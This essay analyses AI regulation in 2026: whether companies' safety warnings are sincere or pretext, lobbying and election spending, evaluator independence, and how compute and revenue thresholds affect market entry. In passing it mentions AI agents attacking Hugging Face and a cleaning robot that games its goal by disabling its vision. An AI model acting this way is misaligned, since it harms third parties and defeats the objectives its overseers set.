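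Congress could require companies to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect them. But insurers might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe, as Anthropic has warned its investors. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts instead award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have become uninsurable ones. Suppose the disaster in the example above has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, and a near miss happens once in ten years. Charging the company $100 billion for each near miss would cost it an average of $10 billion a year, equal to the expected harm from the disaster.

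American courts would struggle to award so much. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages will rarely be constitutional if they are ten or more times the actual loss. If a break-in cost its victim $10 million, the punitive award would usually have to stay below $100 million, a thousandth of the charge in the example. Legislators could set a separate penalty, but someone would have to estimate the chance that a near miss would have become a catastrophe, which is much the same estimate a regulator has to make when deciding whether to approve a model.

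LeCun, who opposes slowing AI down, told an audience in Seoul that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. Airlines and aircraft makers pay for crashes, and few passengers will fly with a company that has many, but governments still require a new type of aircraft to pass safety tests before it can carry passengers.

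## What the record shows about motives

The charge of pretext depends on why people support a law, unlike the arguments about China, liability or the drawbacks of delay. People who make the charge, like people who reject it, often rely on their impression of an executive's character. But the public record contains quite a few actions that are much more likely if a stated fear is real than if it is not.

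### What could separate fear from pretext

Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere in its fear of superintelligence or purely strategic. "Strategic" here means that its leaders consider the danger imaginary and want rules only for their own advantage. The company then calls for regulation. If a sincere company would do so with probability 0.8 and a strategic one with probability 0.6, Bayes' rule gives the chance that this company is sincere as

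0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57%.

The observer has learned little, because companies of both kinds often make such calls. Suppose instead that the company delays its next model although no law requires it. If a sincere company would do that with probability 0.4 and a strategic one with probability 0.1, the chance rises to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%.

Most sincere companies in this example would not delay. A delay is still much better evidence of sincerity than a call for restrictions, because a sincere company is four times as likely to delay as a strategic one. If a company carries on as usual, the chance that it is sincere falls only to 40%, since a sincere company may also carry on for fear that a less careful rival will take the lead.

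All these probabilities are invented, and the result also depends on what the observer believed at the start.

| Earlier belief that the company is sincere | After it calls for regulation | After it delays a model | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 31% | 37% |
| 50% | 57% | 80% | 84% |
| 90% | 92% | 97% | 98% |

The figures in the last column depend on the assumption that, among companies of the same kind, those that call for regulation are no more likely to delay than the others. Someone who starts out very suspicious can see a company do both and still reasonably think it is probably strategic.

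Some companies both fear the danger and want the advantage. Suppose a company with these mixed motives would delay with probability 0.25, and an observer initially considers sincere, mixed and strategic motives equally likely. After a delay, the observer's probabilities would be 53% for sincere, 33% for mixed and 13% for strategic. The delay makes a pure pretext unlikely but does not change the probability of mixed motives.

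The most useful evidence comes from cases where someone who feared a singularity would have acted differently from someone protecting their profits. For example, a person may have warned of the danger before they had any profits to protect, or in private, or even though it hurt their own interests.

### Concern that came before the business

Amodei dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. He cites a paper he wrote that year with five others, including Chris Olah, another Anthropic co-founder. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses modest accidents, such as a cleaning robot that avoids finding messes by switching off its vision. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

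These dates are evidence against the idea that the companies invented the fear to sell products. They are weaker evidence of what the same people want now, because those people have far more money at stake. Forbes estimated Amodei's wealth at $19.8 billion when Anthropic went public in November, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). He would lose about $2 billion if a safety rule lowered the share price by 10%, and he could gain as much if a rule protected Anthropic from competitors.

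Amodei's theory of how Anthropic does good also suits its shareholders. He wants a "Race to the Top", in which careful practices attract employees and customers, so other companies copy them. He writes that this works better if Anthropic is in the lead, though he acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set an example from second place, and that Anthropic's approach draws others into the race to build more capable AI as well as the "Race to the Top". Amodei may be right, but he has an unusually strong incentive to believe that commercial success and safety go together.

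### What the companies asked for in private

In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate to license AI developers. A month later, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials for weaker rules. Some officials wanted the European Union's draft AI Act to classify general-purpose systems as "high risk", which would have brought heavy obligations. OpenAI objected at a meeting in June 2022 and again in a paper that September, arguing that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself high risk. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 left out that classification and gave such models lighter duties. OpenAI said that policymakers had asked for its comments.

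Altman did not strictly contradict himself, since he wanted licenses only above a level of capability that GPT-3 might not have reached. But the episode fits poorly with the theory that OpenAI sought strict rules to shut out competitors. If that had been its plan, it would have had a reason to welcome the high-risk label, because smaller developers would have found the label's requirements harder to meet. OpenAI behaved more like a company that supports regulation in general but tries to avoid the burden of any particular rule.

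The companies faced another test in 2024 with California's SB 1047, which would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments that would have weakened it, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but he stopped short of endorsing it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

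SB 53, the milder law that Anthropic supported a year later, mostly required companies to publish what the largest of them already published. In June 2025, Amodei had called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws "too blunt" and asked for a similar transparency standard at the federal level. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that he said Anthropic already disclosed such information and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies. He argued that companies might stop disclosing it as their models became more powerful. That is a sensible reason for a law, but Anthropic's support for a rule it already followed is weak evidence of its motives.

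The draft bill that Anthropic promoted in Congress in autumn 2026 required that disaster be imminent, so it also fell short of Amodei's public position.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked specialists how common such behavior was. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, grantmakers and people at think tanks in the United States and Europe. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They defined capture as an outcome that harms the public interest and that industry brought about by influencing policymakers.

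Most interviewees worried that industry capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that the companies were aiming for regulatory barriers. One said that developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. The other said that barriers to entry hardly matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy.

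| Means of influence | Interviews that treated it as important |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by warning that rules would help China | 15 of 17 |
| Lobbying and meetings | 13 |
| Funding and promoting academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The standing of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

The interviewees also gave several reasons a company might ask for regulation. One thought some companies really did put public safety first. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies wanted to write their existing practices into law, so that their competitors would have to catch up and they would not have to spend more themselves. Another interviewee said people with more selfish aims could co-opt a sincere company's position.

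The interviews show why "capture" should not be treated as another word for strict rules, but they are weaker evidence of how often each kind of capture occurs. The sample was small, the team found some interviewees through personal referrals, and its definition counts lobbying for weaker rules as capture, which Stigler's followers often do not. One of the reasons also no longer holds, since Anthropic alone took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

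Lobbying figures are consistent with the interviews. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that industry organizations had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. They also report that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. Start-ups also lobby against regulation. Cédric O, a former French minister and co-founder of the AI company Mistral, lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company.

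### The rival committees of 2026

Much of the disagreement became public in the 2026 midterm elections, when two networks of political committees spent heavily on opposite sides. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their total spending and results, with two races still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
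| Prominent donors | Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Their most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against him and an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million for him, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. He lost 39% to 35%. Public First had more success in California with Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and won a House seat.

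The AI industry would not have spent tens of millions of dollars attacking a legislator who had written AI regulation if it wanted regulation to protect itself. The president of one leading company and investors who back many smaller ones funded the attacks, while another leading company funded the opposing side. Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker* reports that Leading the Future's nonprofit affiliate also urged Congress to override state AI laws.

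According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future. He planned to give as much again but backed out after the Bores race, when many OpenAI employees objected. In September he and Altman published their proposal for limits on superintelligence. Brockman may have changed his mind, or he may prefer limits that companies agree on to limits that legislators write. Either way, his donations are better evidence than the proposal of what he wanted from Congress in the first half of the year.

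Anthropic's donations are only slightly better evidence of sincerity than a speech, because a company that wanted rules for its own protection would have donated as readily as one that wanted them for safety. Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $40 million in a little over five hours.

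### Delays, reversals and the share offering

Delaying a product can put a company at a commercial disadvantage. TIME reported in 2024 that Anthropic had finished training an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but did not release it, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and drew the market's attention, and Anthropic launched Claude the following year.

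Amodei's announcement of 30 November 2026 described a larger sacrifice. Besides the six-week training delay, Anthropic would hold back general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the training delay, and that he will extend it in January if he is not satisfied with the company's progress.

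The cost is uncertain, but it can be roughly estimated from Anthropic's share filing. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew by $10 billion in October to reach $81 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). If all of that growth depended on new models, a six-week setback would lower annual revenue by about $14 billion. If only a tenth of it did, the loss would still be about $1.4 billion a year, or 35 times Anthropic's donation to Public First Action.

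But a purely strategic company might also have had reasons to delay. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, and blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power, according to Investing News Network's *Anthropic Starts Marketing Shares Ahead of IPO* (2026). Postponing a large training run might save money in such a period. If that doubles a strategic company's chance of delaying, from 0.1 to 0.2, the delay raises the probability that the company isn't purely strategic from 50% to 67%, instead of to 80%. OpenAI's pause in September is weaker evidence because, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, even a company that cared only about lawsuits would have wanted to check its safeguards.

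Anthropic has also broken or withdrawn promises when they became inconvenient. In 2023 it said it would define ASL-4, its fourth level of safety precautions, before it had a model that needed the third. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with third-level precautions but without the full ASL-4 definition, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The company later said it had defined the dangerous capabilities for ASL-4, but it had not published the detailed warning signs it originally promised.

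The most serious reversal came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but under the new version it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A promise to pause matters most when competitors are close, because the temptation to continue is strongest then, though a sincere company could reason that stopping alone would hand the lead to somebody worse. If a sincere company would drop such a pledge with probability 0.3 and a strategic one with probability 0.6, the reversal halves the odds that the company is sincere. An observer whom the delay had made 80% confident of its sincerity would then be 67% confident.

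Anthropic also kept releasing models after Amodei called for pacing on 12 September. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later, and the hold on new releases did not begin until the autumn. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't. Amodei claims that the company has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points, but outsiders cannot easily check what it would have earned otherwise.

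On 18 November Anthropic priced the largest stock-market debut on record. It and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, and it raised another $26 billion in a private placement. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the buyers in the placement, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The money will help Anthropic develop more capable systems, and the new shareholders will expect a return. The company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh public safety against profit, but shareholders can still sell if it slows down.

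WGCU reports that the seven founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, worth about $2 billion at the offering price. That is only around 1.4% of their estimated combined wealth of $140 billion, so they did not cash out before warning the public. Amodei published his second essay eleven days after trading began. He would have risked more by publishing it before the offering, unless investors had already learned of the delay from the prospectus.

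Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its models could take actions that "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Executives can face lawsuits for misleading investors, so such statements deserve more weight than remarks in a podcast interview. But lawyers rarely worry about including too many warnings, and 94 of the prospectus's more than 300 pages cover risks. The warning also makes it harder for Anthropic to claim later that nobody foresaw the danger.

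### Anthropic, its investors and METR

If the evaluators that Anthropic has invited in secretly depended on it, that would be evidence of pretext, because the company would only appear to accept outside checks. The most popular version of this charge is a September post by the writer Kevin Bass, which drew nearly 5 million views. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* summarizes the post without vouching for it.

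Bass starts with Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor. In early 2025, Moskovitz and his wife moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle. Bass claims that it helps fund the Good Ventures foundation and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which in turn support METR. Forbes estimated the stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be about $12 billion at the November valuation. Moskovitz answered that the shares were entirely in the foundation and brought him "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organization.

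METR does not name Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving among the supporters on its website. It also thanks "many others", so the omission does not rule out a grant, but the page does not confirm this part of the charge.

The page does support a different version, that philanthropies connected with early investors in Anthropic help pay for METR. METR thanks Schmidt Sciences, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt co-founded, and acknowledges recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Anthropic said in May 2021 that Tallinn had led its first large funding round and that Schmidt and Moskovitz had taken part. METR's list gives no amounts and does not show whether those investors still own their shares.

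METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies, but they give it large amounts of free access to their models. It also says it cannot take donations from employees of frontier companies, which is stricter than its earlier policy. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding.

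The personal ties are easier to confirm. According to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before METR, and other staff came from Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that an accountant with comparable ties could not audit the company. Holden Karnofsky has publicly acknowledged his marriage to Daniela Amodei, but the marriage is relevant to METR only if Open Philanthropy's money is.

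Replacing METR with a similar group might not help much. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) looked at the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which had just published conditions for embedded evaluation. He found the same people and much of the same effective altruism money behind many of them. The head of one member, Guidelight, had been OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

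Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess and should not depend on it financially. METR appears to meet that standard for its own finances, though some of its donors might not. Accenture is harder to judge. The reported $200 million a year from Anthropic is less than 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion revenue, but it would matter far more to Faculty, the much smaller AI business inside Accenture that works with Anthropic.

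Anthropic's private dealings with METR reveal more about its motives than the family trees do. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A company that wanted only the appearance of inspection would ask for the same control. Anthropic then dropped much of this demand, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees now have office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can object publicly to a redaction. The METR employees still cannot see the design of the models, and SecureBio, another evaluator, needs permission to publish.

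These terms make a sham less likely, since a critical report would embarrass Anthropic. But the company can end the arrangement at any time, and nobody will know how it responds to a damaging report until METR writes one.

### The critics' own interests

The same tests apply to people who oppose regulation. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of regulatory capture because they seem to serve the accusers' interests. Their examples include statements by Andreessen and Yann LeCun.

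Andreessen and Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in 2025, and their firm invests in many AI companies that stricter rules might hurt. Suppose an investor who sincerely considers the danger imaginary would oppose such rules with probability 0.9, and one who cares only about profit would do the same. If each motive had a 50% chance before the investor opposed the rules, each still has a 50% chance afterward. His donations add little evidence about his motive, because both kinds of investor would expect to profit from them.

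Andreessen opposed licensing even though his firm owns part of OpenAI, and a licensing system that protected the leading companies would have raised the value of that stake. This counts in his favor, but less so because the firm has many more investments in younger companies.

In November 2025, a month after David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, the New York Times reported that his financial disclosures still included at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI. He denied any wrongdoing, and the White House had given him ethics waivers. His holdings do not refute his argument about Anthropic, just as Amodei's shares do not refute the argument for pacing. But because Sacks has these holdings, he would pass the test he set for Anthropic only if he had given something up for his view, and his public record contains little evidence that he has.

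Many of the candidates Leading the Future backed held safe seats and had hardly any record on AI, according to NDTV Profit. Spending money on such candidates makes more sense as a way to gain access to future members of Congress than as a way to win an argument. But after the network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, he came out for state AI rules that its donors opposed.

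### Advocates without a stake in an AI company

The charge of commercial pretext is weakest against supporters of a ban, because a ban would hurt every frontier company. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, for example, want to stop the development that Anthropic's shareholders have just funded.

The coalition also reaches well beyond the left. The signatories of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. They agree on very little else, so anyone who thinks the ban is a pretext would have to attribute a different hidden aim to nearly every prominent supporter. The supporters' agreement does not show that they are right about the danger, since most of them are no better able to judge it than other educated people.

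People who call for restrictions may also have other interests. Authors sell books, nonprofits raise money from frightened donors, and politicians want votes. In a CNBC survey reported by UA.News, 52% of registered voters said that companies should pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules, and 32% wanted development to continue, so a senator who cared only about popularity might well call for a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders's long record of attacking large companies suggests that he would distrust the AI industry even without warnings of extinction, but he has been open about his other reasons.

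Some advocates have risked money or given up projects for their position. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the organization that became MIRI to build superhuman AI as quickly as possible. He gave up that project after deciding it would probably be fatal.

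Jaan Tallinn's actions are the hardest to reconcile with the theory that investors spread alarm to raise the value of their shares. He led Anthropic's first large funding round, but he also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organized the call to prohibit superintelligence. If governments agreed to that prohibition, any Anthropic shares he still owns would probably lose much of their value.

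## Whether safety rules keep competitors out

A law can shield the leading AI companies from competition even if everyone who supported it was sincere, and a company that lobbies for protection may not get any. A rule's effect on newcomers depends on who has to follow it, how much it costs them and how long it delays them.

### Whom the present laws cover

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All four laws use a training-compute threshold, measured in FLOP, but only the American ones also have a revenue test.

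| Law | Operations used in training | Annual revenue | Main duties | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Over 10^23 | No test | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Most makers of language models, including small ones |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Over 10^25 | No test | Also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it | Makers of the largest models |
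| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million for full duties | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments, report incidents within 15 days | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Same | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours, file a disclosure statement and help pay the regulator | Same |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Same | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Same |

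The European Commission (2025) can also designate a model below 10^25 operations as a systemic risk. The five companies in the table are those that MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* listed as the targets of an earlier version of the RAISE Act. New York later adopted California's definition of a covered model. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the state laws in effect reach any major frontier developer in the world, regardless of its home country.

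A newcomer that passes the FLOP threshold but earns less than $500 million has much lighter duties. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. It does not have to publish a safety framework or its risk assessments. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

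According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators answered opponents' objections as the bill advanced by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The industry groups Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The higher threshold spared more start-ups, and the other two changes also made the law easier on the largest companies.

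CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across the states, where strict bills failed and modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. A company that has just crossed the revenue threshold may have to write documents that the leaders already have, but a company with that much revenue is hardly a start-up.

### What compliance costs

The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules for general-purpose models, estimated in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) that compliance would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of what a developer invests in a model. For a $100 million model, that is $70,000 to $1.34 million. The estimate assumes five employees working full-time for three months on each model, at San Francisco salaries. It is based on the European Parliament's draft, which differs from the final Act.

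Having five employees spend three months on compliance costs the same whether the model is large or small. If each employee costs $400,000 a year, the total is $500,000. At the chip rental price assumed earlier, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $17 million, so compliance would add 3%, compared with 0.05% for a $1 billion run. As in the earlier example of a fixed $10 million bill, the smaller developer bears a much heavier burden relative to its spending, but 3% would rarely decide whether a company enters the market.

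A US government estimate was lower still. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers to report on their largest training runs and computing clusters. It expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and estimated that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each. The proposed reports were much simpler than a safety framework, and the rule never took effect.

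AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* warns that compliance estimates are "notoriously unreliable". As an alternative, its author asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours required. This may turn up tasks an agency forgot, but the chatbots' estimates are still guesses rather than measurements.

Regulators' fees could matter more for a company that has just crossed the revenue threshold. New York and Illinois will charge large developers a "pro rata" share of the cost of running the law, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* doesn't specify how to calculate the shares. If an agency spent $10 million a year and five companies paid equally, each would owe $2 million. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.0025% for one that earns $81 billion, as Anthropic does on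 an annualized basis. Dividing the cost in proportion to revenue would remove the difference.

AI may also make compliance cheaper. The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will run evaluations, compile transparency reports and watch for incidents. Small developers would benefit most, because they cannot spread the cost of a compliance department over many products. However, they might have to buy the software from a competitor.

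These figures exclude the cost of delay. A disclosure law barely slows a company down, but delay could be the largest cost of any system that requires developers to get permission.

### How a fixed threshold catches newcomers later

A FLOP threshold set in law stays fixed while training runs grow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives training costs of $50,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4, a more than 800-fold increase in about four years. According to Epoch AI research cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), the computing power used for frontier models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 each year.

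A developer whose largest run takes C operations, and who multiplies that by g each year, reaches a threshold of T operations in

ln(T / C) / ln g

years. With g at 4.5, a newcomer that trains with 10^24 operations today passes the European limit for systemic risk in about a year and a half and the American limit in about three years. It need not have gained on the leaders at all in that time, because they would have grown just as fast.

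Epoch had counted 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by early 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, including between 45 and 148 above 10^26. If a law instead covered models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, it would capture about 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028. A moving threshold would keep the burden on the leading developers, but it would also exempt older models that are still as dangerous as before. California's legislators anticipated that smaller companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk. They told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year but kept the decision for themselves.

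The European law has no revenue test, so it is more likely to catch a small company. The law firm Quinn Emanuel argues that many models above the FLOP threshold are far smaller than the best-known ones, and that rising compliance costs make them less competitive. A developer may have to notify the Commission before it finishes training. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains, but it keeps the extra duties if the Commission disagrees. Making that argument is easier for a company with a legal department.

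Some newcomers can stay below a compute threshold by distillation, training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Training the stronger model may have taken 10^26 operations, while training the new one takes far fewer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a counting method that leaves out the stronger model's training, which *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) calls a loophole. Closing it would make the law better at identifying capable models but would also take away a cheap way for small companies to compete.

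A company can also cross the revenue threshold suddenly. The threshold is based on the previous calendar year's revenue, including that of affiliates, so a start-up becomes a large developer if a large company buys it. A company whose sales grow tenfold in a year, as Anthropic's once did, could go from $50 million to the threshold in that time. In Illinois, it would then have at least 90 days before it had to hire an auditor, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

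### What Europe's privacy law did to small firms

The American AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured whether they keep competitors out. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators began to enforce in May 2018, has a longer record. It requires a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide revenue for a violation.

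Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the GDPR's effect on web technology in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). They repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 websites to see which outside vendors, such as advertising and analytics companies, each used. In the week after enforcement began, sites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU and were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones. Concentration among vendors rose by 17%, mostly because Google's and Facebook's relative shares grew.

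They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. A market in which one company has 40% and six others have 10% each has an index of

0.40² + 6 × 0.10² = 0.22.

A 17% rise would take the largest company from 40% to just under 46% if the others shrank equally. That gain is substantial, but in the study the overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018. It persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators examined most closely.

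Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found a larger effect on phone apps in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019, they concluded that the law caused about a third of apps to leave and that half as many new ones entered. In their economic model, the benefit consumers get from apps eventually falls by about a third, because nobody can tell in advance which of the missing apps would have been popular. Other changes in the Play Store during those years could explain some of the decline.

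Both studies support the claim that a well-meant rule can help large firms, and they are stronger evidence than a theoretical argument. But the GDPR applied to a student with a free app as well as to Google, with only minor exceptions for small firms. An app may cost a few thousand dollars to make, so even a modest legal bill can persuade its developer to withdraw it. By contrast, a developer covered by SB 53 has already bought over $170 million worth of computing for one model, at the prices used earlier.

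The web study's point about liability may apply more directly to AI. A website could be liable for what its vendors did with visitors' data, so it had a reason to keep the big, familiar vendors. A bank that worries about regulators might likewise prefer an AI model from an audited company, even if the law exempts smaller suppliers from audits. An exempt supplier would then have to pay for an audit anyway or lose the customer.

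### The Civil Aeronautics Board

Rules can exclude competitors far more effectively when officials decide who may enter the market. Under a 1938 law, an American airline needed a certificate from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly between states. Airlines already operating received theirs almost automatically. A newcomer had to prove that "public convenience and necessity" required its service, and existing airlines could argue against it at the hearing.

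George Stigler used the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1971 as an example of regulation that keeps competitors out, and a 1975 investigation by Edward Kennedy's Senate subcommittee supported him. Between 1950 and 1974, 79 companies had applied to enter scheduled domestic service, and the board had approved none. World Airways asked in 1967 to offer low-fare flights between New York and Los Angeles. The board held the request for more than six years, then dismissed it because the evidence was out of date.

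Airlines that flew only within California did not need the board's permission. In 1974 the 338-mile flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost $18.75, or about 5.5 cents a mile, while the regulated 399-mile flight from Boston to Washington cost $41.67, or about 10.4 cents a mile. Better weather and fuller planes in California explain some of the gap, but Congress found the comparison persuasive enough to pass the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978, and new airlines soon entered the market.

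When Congress deregulated the airlines, it kept the safety rules. The Federal Aviation Administration continued to certify aircraft, pilots and airlines, and newcomers still had to pass its tests. The lesson for AI therefore depends on the grounds on which officials can refuse a license. A license that any developer receives after passing a published test would work like the aviation safety rules, but a department that could refuse one because the country has enough frontier developers, or because the department needs more time, would have the kind of control over entry that the Civil Aeronautics Board had.

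New York's disclosure statement is much milder than either. A large developer must file one to operate in the state, but it doesn't have to prove that its model is safe or that anyone needs it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version, includes a similar requirement, and a company that ignores it would owe $1,000 a day plus the unpaid fees.

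### How the proposals would affect entry

| Proposal | What a newcomer would have to do | Likely effect on entry |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish documents and report incidents | Small if new firms have lighter duties |
| Audits | Hire a qualified auditor every year | Small, but larger if auditors are scarce |
| Licensing | Get permission before training or release | Possibly severe, depending on delay and officials' discretion |
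| Waiting period | Hold back each new frontier model from work on its successor | Helps companies behind the frontier until they reach it |
| Ban on superintelligence | Stay below a limit on capability or computing power | Closes the frontier to everyone, and may protect existing models |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an audit. The small number of qualified auditors may be a bigger problem than the price. If the leading companies hire most of them on long contracts, a newcomer could be unable to get an audit even if it is willing to pay. A state could prevent this by training auditors itself or by extending the deadline for a company that has tried to find one.

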